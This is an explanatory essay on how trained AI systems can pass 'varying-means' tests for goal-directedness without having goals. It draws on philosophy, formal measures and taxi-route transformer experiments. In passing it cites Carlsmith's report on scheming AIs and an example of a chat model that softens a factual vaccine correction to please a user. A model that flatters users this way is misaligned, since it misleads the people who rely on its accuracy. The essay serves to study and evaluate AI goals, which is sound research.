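# False positives for goal-directedness in trained AI systems

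## What a varying-means test is and how a trained system can pass it without a goal

A varying-means test is a method for judging whether an animal or a machine has a goal. The tester blocks or changes the usual way of reaching some outcome and checks whether the animal or machine reaches it another way. Physiologists ran such tests on frogs in the nineteenth century. AI researchers now run them on trained systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting a neural network to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A trained system can pass for reasons other than having a goal. Its training data may already have contained the blocked case, it may copy the moves of people who did have the goal, or separate software may have restarted it until something worked.

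### Filings, Romeo and the frog

William James gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; preface signed 1890). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever without passing round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line when nothing stands between them, but if someone builds a wall, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it reaches the magnet depends on accident, while Romeo changes his path to reach the same end. James also contrasted air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, with a live frog in the same jar, which swims back down until it finds the rim. "Again the fixed end, the varying means!" he wrote, and he took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as his criterion for the presence of mind.

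In the stock experiment of William James's day, a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often wipe with the left foot instead. James reports that Pflüger and Lewes argued no mere trigger mechanism could do this, since the right trigger of a shotgun does not fire the left barrel when the right one is empty. James would not rule on whether they had done justice to everything in the case. He noted that sometimes the stump only waves in the air, and that plants and digestive organs also produce useful results by what most people take to be blind mechanism. In the next chapter, he described the frog's spinal cord as an arrangement of cells and fibres that converts skin irritation into defensive movement, almost with the regularity of a jumping-jack. The best-known early example of passing the varying-means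 test therefore already had a rival explanation in James's own book.

Researchers still apply the criterion to machines. *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, a 2026 paper on natural and artificial systems, treats a goal as a target position in a space of possible states and measures competence by how well a system reaches it from different starting positions.

### Persistence and plasticity

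Twentieth-century philosophers split James's idea into two criteria, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an end if the system can reach that end from different starting points or by different paths. It is persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to stop it from reaching the end. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) illustrates both with a rat in a maze that has food at the centre. The rat gets to the food from any entrance, and when someone blocks a passage it finds another. The paper takes plasticity from R. B. Braithwaite (1947) and persistence from Ernest Nagel (1977).

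Both criteria admit things that nobody would say have a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives the example of a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom wherever it is released and rolls back after a nudge. Kodaj replies that the marble fails a proper test, because barriers on the inside of the bowl would stop it halfway. That seems right, and it is a reason to block the route as well as change the starting point. Rivers are a harder case, because a river detours round every obstacle on its way to the sea, yet nobody thinks that reaching the sea is its goal. In the encyclopedia entry *Teleology*, Beckner (1967) attributes this example to an imagined critic of the criteria.

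George Sommerhoff, Nagel and others tried to exclude rivers by requiring independence. An automatic target-tracker could in principle point anywhere, whatever the target's position, and it points the right way only because of a special internal linkage. A river's course is not independent of the terrain in this way. Bedau found fault with several versions of the requirement. Requiring two independent variables admits a pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces admits a steel pendulum bob above a magnet. Requiring coordination between those forces excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammalian blood at about 90% water, a standard example of a system with a goal. Bedau blames the attempt to define goals without reference to value. Kodaj doubts that value is the missing piece. His counterexample is a man who counts the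 blades of grass in his garden for no reason, an activity with a goal that is neither good nor bad.

There is a way to keep the test without asking it to settle the definition. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, separates two questions that he thinks Nagel ran together, namely how people tell that a process is goal-directed and what makes it so. Seeing a process get round an obstacle helps with telling, and it can mislead. (Even that much is in dispute where formal measures are concerned: *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the position that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.)

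The test looks for a persistent goal, which is a state inside the system that selects among means, stays the same when the means change, and would change what the system pursues if it were altered. In Beckner's example of a guided rocket, a pilot who watches the rocket follow him through every evasive manoeuvre has no doubt about its goal. He is right if the rocket carries a setting that picks each turn, stays the same from one turn to the next, and would send the rocket elsewhere if an engineer altered it. The river has no such setting, because gravity and the local terrain determine each bend and the sea plays no part.

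A varying-means test gives a false positive when a system passes but the part credited with a persistent goal does not have one. Whether a pass is a false positive therefore depends on which part is credited. James reports that the physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that they often still escaped from under a glass bell by going down and round the rim. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres were not the only seat of the frog's intellect. The frogs could pass with or without their hemispheres, so the experiment bore only on which part of the animal deserved the credit. In an AI system, the goal could be credited to the trained model, the software around it, or the two together.

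### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent today is usually a language model that acts through other software. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, typically a word or part of a word. Developers set the weights in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts the next piece well across an enormous body of writing, including books, web pages, program code and forum threads. Later training adjusts the same weights further, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which software or people score the model's outputs and the training procedure makes high-scoring ones more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, including while the agent works on a task.

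Anything the agent learns during a task must therefore reach the model as text. The context window is the text a language model can read at one step, including its instructions and the record of its actions. If a download failed a minute ago, the model's next output can reflect that only if the error message is in the window.

A sampling program turns the network's probabilities into an action. It draws the next piece of text at random according to them, adds it to the window and runs the network again. The same model with the same window may therefore produce a different command the second time.

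Some of a model's outputs are requests for tools, which are ordinary programs that run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the scaffold, runs the tools. The scaffold also feeds the model prompts, stores notes and determines when to stop. Many sources call it a "harness".

### A blocked build

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to build a program, which means turning its source code into something that runs. The build needs packages, which are code written by other programmers and normally come from a server on the internet. A firewall blocks that server. The agent's request fails, and the scaffold puts the error message into the context window. The model then outputs a command to fetch the packages from a mirror, another server that holds copies. The firewall blocks the mirror too. The agent then searches the machine,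 finds a local copy of the packages, and uses it to build the program.

That is two reroutes, a reroute being a switch to another means after something has blocked the first. On its face the agent did what Romeo does at the wall. At least seven explanations fit the record:

- Training coverage, meaning how much of the space of test situations (blocked ones included) the training data already contained, was high, and trying a mirror is a learned response to a familiar error message.
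- The model copies demonstrators, since programmers who really did want their programs to build wrote much of the material it learned from, and their next move after a failed download was often a mirror.
- The network is producing a character, a persona whose words and actions it generates, and this one is an engineer who does not give up.
- The written instruction to make the program build is still in the context window at each step, and the model follows it afresh every time.
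- Chance supplied the new means, because random sampling gave a different command on the next attempt and eventually one of them worked.
- A retry loop, scaffold code that starts the model again until it meets a stopping condition, kept the attempts coming when the model would have stopped.
- The model has a persistent goal of its own, a state in the network that selects among the server, the mirror and the local copy.

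More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A retry loop gives a model more chances to succeed by luck, and copied demonstrations may show up as a character. Coverage and copying occur separately more often than one might expect. A developer who uses reinforcement learning to train a model on thousands of builds with dead servers covers the blocked case without any human demonstrator, while a model may copy programmers' general persistence in a situation that none of them ever faced.

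The written instruction shows why it matters which part of the system is credited with the goal. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) claims that current language models treat each turn as a new problem and take their objectives again from the latest prompt. If that is true of the coding agent, only a line of text persisted after the server was blocked. For the agent as a whole, that line fits the definition of a persistent goal quite well. Together with the model it selects among means, it is the same before and after the switch to the mirror, and replacing it with an instruction to write documentation would change what the agent pursues. Crediting the whole agent with a goal would then be correct, but crediting the weights alone would be a false positive. It is unclear how far the claim applies to the coding agent. The paper illustrates it with a chat model that softens a factual correction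 about vaccines to keep the user comfortable, which is quite different from an agent that keeps to a task through two failed downloads.

A model's own goal can also take more than one form. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. In the clean case, the network's processing divides into a goal and a general engine for achieving goals, so changing the goal redirects the whole engine. In the messy case, apparent goals emerge from many locally triggered heuristics and impulses, with no sharp line between aims, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith suspects that people fall somewhere in between. He expects pressure to perform quickly in a narrow range of situations to favour heuristics, and pressure to handle varied situations to favour explicit reasoning about means. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a system trained to play the video game StarCraft,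 which adapts to some kinds of variation in ways that reliably help it win but is brittle in other respects.

The coding agent would pass this test if its network had one heuristic for trying mirrors and another for searching the disk. It might then fail when the only fix was to rewrite the program so that it no longer needed the package. Carlsmith also describes a more minimal view, which he does not adopt. On this view, a trained model is a policy that scores well on its training distribution, and its competence elsewhere gives no grounds for predicting that its actions will point in one coherent direction. Passing the test on a single blocked build gives little reason to abandon that view.

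### Why trained systems are harder to judge than animals

Natural selection gives animals something like training coverage. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose position Okasha reviews, held that an evolved program guides an organism's goal-directed processes, and the spinal frog's left-footed wiping could conceivably be a response that natural selection had already built in. Telling a prepared response from a goal is therefore an old problem, and it is harder with trained systems.

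A psychologist who raises a rat knows which mazes it has run and can build a new one, but someone testing a commercial language model often cannot tell whether a blocked situation is new to the model. The training data may run to trillions of words, and developers rarely publish it. In the running example, the situation is almost certainly not new, because failed downloads are among the most common annoyances in programming and advice on getting around them is all over the web.

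The content of the training data matters as much as its size. The frog's nervous system was not formed by fitting it to records of other creatures escaping from jars, but developers pretrain language models on records of people pursuing goals, including their setbacks and second attempts. A network that predicts such records well will reroute when blocked, whether or not any state inside it functions as a goal. This false positive differs from the marble in the bowl, whose motion has no goal behind it, because the agent's use of a mirror may reflect many goals held by the programmers who wrote the training data.

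Developers routinely run the same weights in different scaffolds, with different instructions and tools, so a system that passes the test in one arrangement may not pass in another. Goltz could cut the hemispheres out of a frog, but he could not run the same spinal cord in a different frog. Because the parts of an AI system can be changed separately, its testers have options that the physiologists never had. A tester can switch off the retry loop, rewrite the instruction, or restart the coding agent a hundred times from the moment the server failed, and see which change stops the rerouting.

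## Formal arguments about what behaviour alone can show

Someone who tests an AI system from the outside has only a record of the situations it met and what it did in each. Any finite record like this could also come from a lookup table that matches situations to actions without choosing anything. How much this matters depends on how big the table would have to be and whether the tester can make a change that the table's entries don't cover.

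### Block's conversation machine

The best-known version of the argument is about intelligence. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that a machine could pass with no intelligence at all. Block considers all the conversations that people could type in an hour, a number that is enormous but finite because English has a finite number of words. He imagines a large, well-funded team going through them and recording on tape every one in which a given party's replies are sensible.

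Block describes a machine that converses with a judge by looking up recorded conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. If the programmers have done their job, the machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, including sentences the judge never types. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it prints.

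He extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. A creature whose eyes work like a film camera can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time, so a team could in principle list those too and build a robot that acts in every situation as a person would. This robot would pass any varying-means test, because its table would have an entry for every wall anyone could put in front of it. Yet it would have no persistent goal in the sense used here, because the team selected the means beforehand and nothing inside the robot selects among them. An engineer who wanted to send it somewhere else would have to rewrite the entries one at a time.

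Block considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since people could say of any machine that its intelligence belongs to its designers. He answers that a machine with its own methods of learning and solving problems shows its own intelligence, even if people gave it those methods. Trained networks are hard to classify this way. Nobody wrote their responses in by hand, but when a coding agent tries a mirror after a failed download, some programmer on a forum may well have thought of that move first. Block's example of Jones fits copying better than the tape machine does. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, so his brilliant games are not evidence that he is brilliant.

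An obvious objection to Block's lookup table is that it would be too big to build. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his target is a claim about what "intelligent" means, and a machine that is merely possible is enough to refute such a claim. He adds that anyone who excludes the table for being too big has put a condition on the machine's inner workings, and so has conceded that behaviour alone does not settle whether it is intelligent.

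Unlike Block, a tester wants to know whether the system being tested is a lookup table, and size is very useful for answering that question.

### Counting doors

Suppose a simulated animal learns to reach food in a building with 10 doors, and the simulator randomly opens or shuts each door at the start of every training episode. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible layouts, so in a million episodes the animal would see each one about a thousand times. It could then pass any test with shut doors by remembering what worked in that layout. Passing therefore shows very little about whether the animal is goal-directed.

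With 40 doors there are 2^40 layouts, about 1.1 trillion, and a billion training episodes can cover less than 0.1% of them. If the tester draws 100 layouts at random, the chance that none of them appeared in training is over 90%. An animal that finds the food in all 100 is therefore not looking up layouts memorised in training.

An animal that reaches the food in every layout may still have no goal. The building could be a row of rooms with a door between each room and the next, a side passage to the left of each door that leads round it, and food always in the last room. An animal that walks forward, and turns left at a shut door, will reach the food in all 1.1 trillion layouts. It needs only a table with two entries, one for an open door and one for a shut door, and a single training episode contains about twenty examples of each. Training covered less than a thousandth of the layouts,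 but it covered both door states, which are all that this animal responds to.

Random doors also test only the kind of obstacle seen in training. Other kinds can be much harder, as researchers found when they forced detours on models trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

Moving the food distinguishes the left-turning animal from one that chooses its route by where the food is. If the tester puts the food in a room behind the starting point, where the animal can smell it, the second animal turns round, while the left-turning one goes through the same doors as before and reaches an empty room.

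Either result can be misread. An animal that walks to the empty room might still have a persistent goal of reaching the last room, and the tester could check this by blocking a side passage as well. An animal that turns round might be following another local rule, such as "go where the smell is stronger". That rule fails when the only route to the food first leads away from it. William James's frog passed a test of this sort when it swam down, away from the air, to get out from under the jar.

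### Two ways to score a record

Computer scientists have tried to turn such judgements into numbers. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description gives the system's response to each input directly. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Their method adds up how well all the candidate goals predict the recorded actions, giving a probability M_g, and does the same for all the candidate devices, giving M_d. With even odds beforehand, Bayes' rule then gives

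$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested their method for telling agents from devices on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device in this world responds only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to 1. When the triangle followed the walls, the method put the probability that it was a device at 1.00, to two decimal places, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicted the path far better than the goal of reaching any balloon did. The researchers note that one may be tempted to describe such a system as wanting to avoid walls.

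The left-turning animal is a harder case than the wall-follower. In the corridor, its rule and the goal of reaching the food predict the same moves, so more episodes hardly change the odds between the two explanations. The odds change only when the tester creates a situation where the explanations predict different moves, for example by moving the food.

The method would probably classify a table with full coverage of the 10-door building as an agent. In the version meant for any system, each device gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of its description, so a device that needs 1,024 separate entries starts with almost no weight, while the goal "reach the food" has a short description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that a short program that works out the best route is also a device and makes the same moves as the table, which limits how strongly the odds can favour an agent.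 They suggest also weighting programs by running time to reduce this effect.

"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" allows a system to count as an agent even if it does no planning. One of its examples is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The paper's probability that a system is an agent measures which description serves an observer better, so someone who reads it as evidence of a goal stored inside the system has a false positive. In the grid-world example, a triangle that a person steers by hand to the magenta balloon gets the same 940 to 1 odds of being an agent as one that follows a lookup table.

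MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. For a system with policy π,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

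Here D runs over the system's decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The candidates π' are model policies that pursue U with varying competence. For each achievable level of success, the candidate is the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids any assumption about the system beyond its level of success.

Their worked example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best candidate also goes towards it 80% of the time. The average log-probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the most that a single two-way choice allows. (A mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, since its moves are just as predictable from U.)

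Suppose U rewards reaching the food quickly in the 10-door building, so that each door has one best move. A lookup table that always gives that move scores 10 times 0.69, or 6.9, which is the maximum. A system that plans its route and the left-turning animal get the same score, because the formula depends only on the policy and all three have the same policy.

Moving the food changes the scores. Suppose the food is equally likely to be ahead or behind, the animal can smell which, and it makes one choice, forward or back. An animal that goes to the food scores 0.69 for getting it. The left-turner always goes forward, so it scores 0.69 for reaching the last room. It scores 0 for getting the food, because no food-seeking candidate can predict its choice better than a coin flip does. The formula gives the two animals different scores because the experiment made them behave differently.

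MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early move leads them to different states. They suggest that watching how behaviour changes under interventions might separate "true" goals from ones that only happen to fit, but they leave this to future work. They also prove that if a system can affect an end only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the end. For example, if an animal's food is always in the last room, the animal scores at least as high for reaching that room as for getting the food, so a high score for food cannot show that food is its goal.

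The score also falls as a goal gets easier. On a small grid, widening the target from one square to four along each of two edges lowered the best policy's score for reaching it, because more policies would have done well anyway. For the same reason, a varying-means test is weak evidence of goal-directedness if most detours lead to the food.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera look for a measure that is easier to compute. They test whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give reward in only a few states. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues adjust for ability. They divide how far a model beats random play by how far it would beat random play if it fully used its capabilities, which they estimate from separate subtasks.

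### Whether there is a fact to measure

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that all such scores measure the fit between a system and the framework someone used to describe it. One technical objection is that random and optimal behaviour look the same if there is no cheese in the grid, or if the mouse ends up in the same black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for anything it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that what counts as affecting an outcome depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. They also add a second mouse that can see and respond to the first one's choice. Each decision then depends on the other, so the single-agent formalism no longer applies, and the game-theoretic replacements grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

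A deeper objection is that behaviour cannot settle exactly what a goal is. A mouse that comes for cheese may want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may or may not still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. For any goal that fits a record of behaviour, a narrower goal with an extra condition fits just as well. If a tennis player has won every match quickly, the record fits both the goal of winning and the goal of winning within a certain time. The objection seems right, and no finite set of tests removes the problem. How much this matters depends on what the tester needs to know. A tester can separate any two goals that predict different behaviour by building a situation in which the predictions differ. For a coding agent, it may be enough to learn whether it wants a working program or only an error-free log.

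Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals can show what its goals are. Two systems can pursue the same end through quite different mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is weak support for a general conclusion, because they acknowledge that the type of classifier may be at fault, and probe studies usually use activations, the values a network computes while processing an input, which may be easier to interpret than raw weights.

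Much of their case rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and so does the best reply to it. Dennett's intentional stance predicts what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Xu and Rivera summarise his view as, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description works. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts from the same idea. It argues that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can sort agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues attempt. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that people who build on Dennett should give up the claim to objective measurement.

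An interpretationist can accept every step of the argument and still hold that having a goal is just predictable success over enough changes. If "it is after the food" keeps predicting the animal's moves through new layouts, moved food and blocked passages, then the animal is after the food, whatever mechanism produces the moves. The left-turner is still a false positive, because the description fails as soon as the food moves. But a table that covered every change anyone could make would have the goal, which Block would deny. This disagreement is narrow in practice, because no such table could exist for a rich environment, and the 1,024-entry table for 10 doors fails when a builder adds an eleventh.

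Interpretationism is also hard to apply in practice. It sets no threshold for how well attributing a goal must predict a system's behaviour before the system counts as having that goal, and it gives little guidance on which part of a composite system has the goal. If a retry loop keeps restarting a model, the whole agent may be very predictable as something that wants the build to succeed. Finding out whether the model alone is predictable in that way requires running it without the loop.

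The 2026 proposal *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* rejects the idea that having a goal is nothing more than being well described as having one. It offers criteria and intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one, across simple physical systems, organisms and AI. The corridor illustrates how such a test could work. If an animal keeps a record of the food's location and plans from it, an engineer can redirect it in every layout by changing that record, without changing the building. Changing one entry of the table alters the route in only one of the 1,024 layouts, and changing "left" to "right" in the local rule only makes the animal walk into walls.

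Editing the record and checking whether the animal goes to a different room comes close to a direct test for a persistent goal. The test works only if the engineer can find the record, and it does not answer the granularity objection, because the engineer still has to say what the record represents. But granularity is less of a problem for this test than for scores of behaviour, because whether the edit sends the animal to a different room does not depend on what anyone calls the goal.

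### Making the end worthless

Outcome devaluation is an older intervention from psychology that needs no access to the subject's internals. The experimenter trains a subject to perform an action that earns some outcome, makes the outcome worthless, and checks whether the action continues. A subject that acts for the sake of the outcome stops, but a habitual action continues because it is triggered by a cue that was present when the action was rewarded. Moving the food tests whether the animal's route depends on the food's location, while devaluation tests whether its effort depends on the food's value. An animal following either the full table or the left-turning rule would fail the devaluation test, because it would still work its way around every shut door to reach food it no longer has any use for.

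The test has to run without feedback. If the subject finds out during the test that the action now earns nothing, it may stop through ordinary learning from the missing reward.

A subject that wants the right thing can also fail a devaluation test because it has lost track of what its actions lead to. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy people did, but more often kept responding after learning that some of the outcomes were worthless. One explanation is that the patients' habits were too strong. Another is that they had a weak grasp of which response earned which outcome, and they did know less about this than healthy people.

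Schulz and Scheuber propose an outcome-devaluation test for language-model agents. They want to find out what they can learn from a machine about compulsive behaviour in people, but the design works equally well as a test for false positives. An agent learns by reward to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either silently, in a separate phase where the outcome stops earning reward, or openly, by telling the agent that the outcome no longer counts for anything. The agent then responds to the cues again without feedback. If excess habit makes the agent ignore the devaluation, this should happen only after long training, and the agent should still know which response earns what. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, the agent should ignore the devaluation after both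 brief and long training, and should have poor knowledge of the outcomes.

They do not trust these results on their own, for two reasons. First, simple tasks of this kind have many solutions, so the agent's choices do little to narrow down the explanation. Second, a language model's training text describes how people behave when a reward loses its value, so an agent that stops when told the outcome is worthless may be reproducing a pattern from that text. They call this explanation extrapolation from the training text. They audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and found none that had ruled it out with a test.

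A false positive can therefore persist after devaluation, just as it can when a door is shut, so Schulz and Scheuber add two controls. The first is an untrained copy of the agent that gets the training history as text in its context window. If that copy behaves like the trained agent, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading a description. The second control silences the pathway inside the network that links the cue directly to the response. On the excess-habit account, the agent should then start to respect the devaluation, and on the other account it should not. Because the input stays the same, extrapolation from the input cannot explain a change in behaviour. They rely mainly on this second control, which works only if researchers can tell the agent's habitual components from its goal-directed ones.

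## Rerouting experiments on networks whose training data is known

Researchers who train a network on data they chose can tell which blocked situations that data includes. They can train two networks for the same task on different data, force both off the usual route, and compare how well each recovers.

### Forced detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with taxi directions. They combined pickup and drop-off points from New York's taxi records with a map of Manhattan containing 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each ride as a line of text containing the origin, the destination, a compass direction for each move and an end marker. Then they trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in such lines without giving them the map.

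They built three sets of training rides:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million rides, each taking the shortest route between a real pickup and drop-off.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million rides, each taking the route that would be shortest under one of 50 random patterns of traffic.
- **Random walks:** 91 million rides that start at a random intersection and follow random streets for 3 to 100 moves. The "destination" is wherever the walk ends.

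All the networks gave valid directions at least 96% of the time for pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data. The shortest-path network found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

Next, the researchers replaced the network's move with another legal one, with a fixed probability at each step, and let the ride continue from there. Random detours used a randomly chosen legal move, and adversarial detours used the legal move that the network rated least likely. Every replacement left a legal route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of rides that were still valid.

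| Training rides | Type of detour | No forced moves | 1% forced | 10% forced | 50% forced | 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
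| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

The standard errors are as large as 5 percentage points, which is far too small to affect the pattern. Shortest-path rides average about 38 moves, so when 1% of moves are forced, about 32% of rides contain at least one forced move. About a third of the rides failed, so by this rough count one forced move was usually enough to make a ride fail.

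The training data explains why. Every ride in the shortest-path data follows the best route to its destination, so the network was never trained on a record of a taxi taking a detour. A single forced turn produces such a record. The random walks, by contrast, consist almost entirely of detours.

The networks also differed in size and amount of training data, which could have confounded the comparison. The shortest-path network had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion. But the noisy shortest-path network was as large as the random-walk network and processed more text over five passes through its data (about 8.4 billion items against 4.7 billion). It still handled detours no better than the small network did. The variety of the routes is therefore the most likely cause, although there was only one training run of each kind.

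The random-walk network had very high training coverage on average. Its training rides contain about 4.5 billion moves, and there are about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination, so each combination came up about 200 times on average. This coverage is closer to that of the building with 10 doors than the one with 40. But it was very uneven, because random walks seldom get far from where they start. Half of the training rides ended within about 9 moves of their origin, so the data contains far fewer examples of reaching a destination 40 moves away.

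Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They used two networks that other researchers had trained to predict the next move, one on championship games and one on synthetic games. When 1% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, the network trained on championship games completed 66% of games without an illegal move, and the network trained on synthetic games completed 99%. With 10% replaced, the figures were 5% and 97%. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games leave out most of the positions that a random move leads to.

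The Othello test has no destination, and a game counts as a success if every move is legal. The synthetic network recovers from almost every detour, but it only has to keep making legal moves to do so. Its score is evidence that it learned the rules, but not evidence for or against its having a goal.

### A map and a compass inside the taxi network

Vafa and colleagues attributed the fragile routes to the networks' failure to learn a coherent map. The usual checks had not revealed this failure. Nearly 100% of the networks' next moves were legal, and a probe (a simple classifier trained to read a variable from a network's internal activations) recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. To show that legal moves are weak evidence of a coherent map, they describe a version of Connect-4 with 7 columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes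 a legal move in over 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board.

The researchers' own check compares two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. Both routes leave the taxi in the same place, so the same continuations should be possible after either one. The random-walk network treated the two routes alike in only 50% of cases, and the shortest-path network in 10%. When the researchers drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's rides, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

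Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the same random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and found an accurate map. Each intersection has its own pattern of activations, and for 99.6% of intersections they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time. A probe that predicted where each street leads was right 89% of the time at intersections it had not been trained on.

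They also showed that the network uses the position pattern. In 200 trials they put the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the pattern to represent a second intersection, also one move away but in another direction. The network gave the correct move for the second intersection in 93% of trials. It never gave that move without the edit, and gave it 8% of the time when they used a random intersection's pattern instead.

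Another component, which Beckmann and colleagues call the "goal compass", is a signal in the activations that encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set it to point somewhere else, the taxi travelled in that direction for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, over 99% of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random signal of the same size left the share at 94%. Some of these remaining successes after the compass was removed may be luck, because any ride that touched the destination within 128 moves counted as a success.

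If the map is accurate, the illegal moves may come from overlap between the patterns for about 4,500 intersections, which the network packs into a small part of its activations. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then produce a move that is legal there but illegal where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups don't lead to illegal moves, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

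The signal weakens mostly in situations that training rarely covered. A forced move does no special damage by itself, but a long series of them leaves the taxi far from its destination late in the ride. With 75% adversarial detours, 32% of the taxi's positions were at least 40 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go, against 0.4% in rides like those used for training. Strengthening the correct position signal after every move raised success on this test from 63% to 72%. (That 63% comes from 1,000 rides and is higher than the 51% in the table, which has a standard error of 5 points.)

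The reanalysis doesn't change the detour results. It undermines the explanation for them only in the case of the random-walk network, whose strange reconstructed map seems to come from the network losing track of the taxi's position on a good internal map. For the shortest-path networks, its findings mostly match those of Vafa and colleagues. By the same 90% standard, the position was readable for only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one, and their success rates with 75% adversarial detours were 0.0% and 0.2%.

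Yet both of those networks have a goal compass that steers the taxi, with typical errors of 26 and 23 degrees. They fail detours because they are bad at keeping track of where they are. A smaller random-walk network showed the same pattern during training. After 1,500 training steps, its compass was accurate to about 25 degrees and it completed 4% of detour rides. After 300,000 steps, its compass had improved only to 18 degrees, but it completed 77%. A tester who saw only the early failures might have wrongly concluded that nothing inside the network pointed towards the destination.

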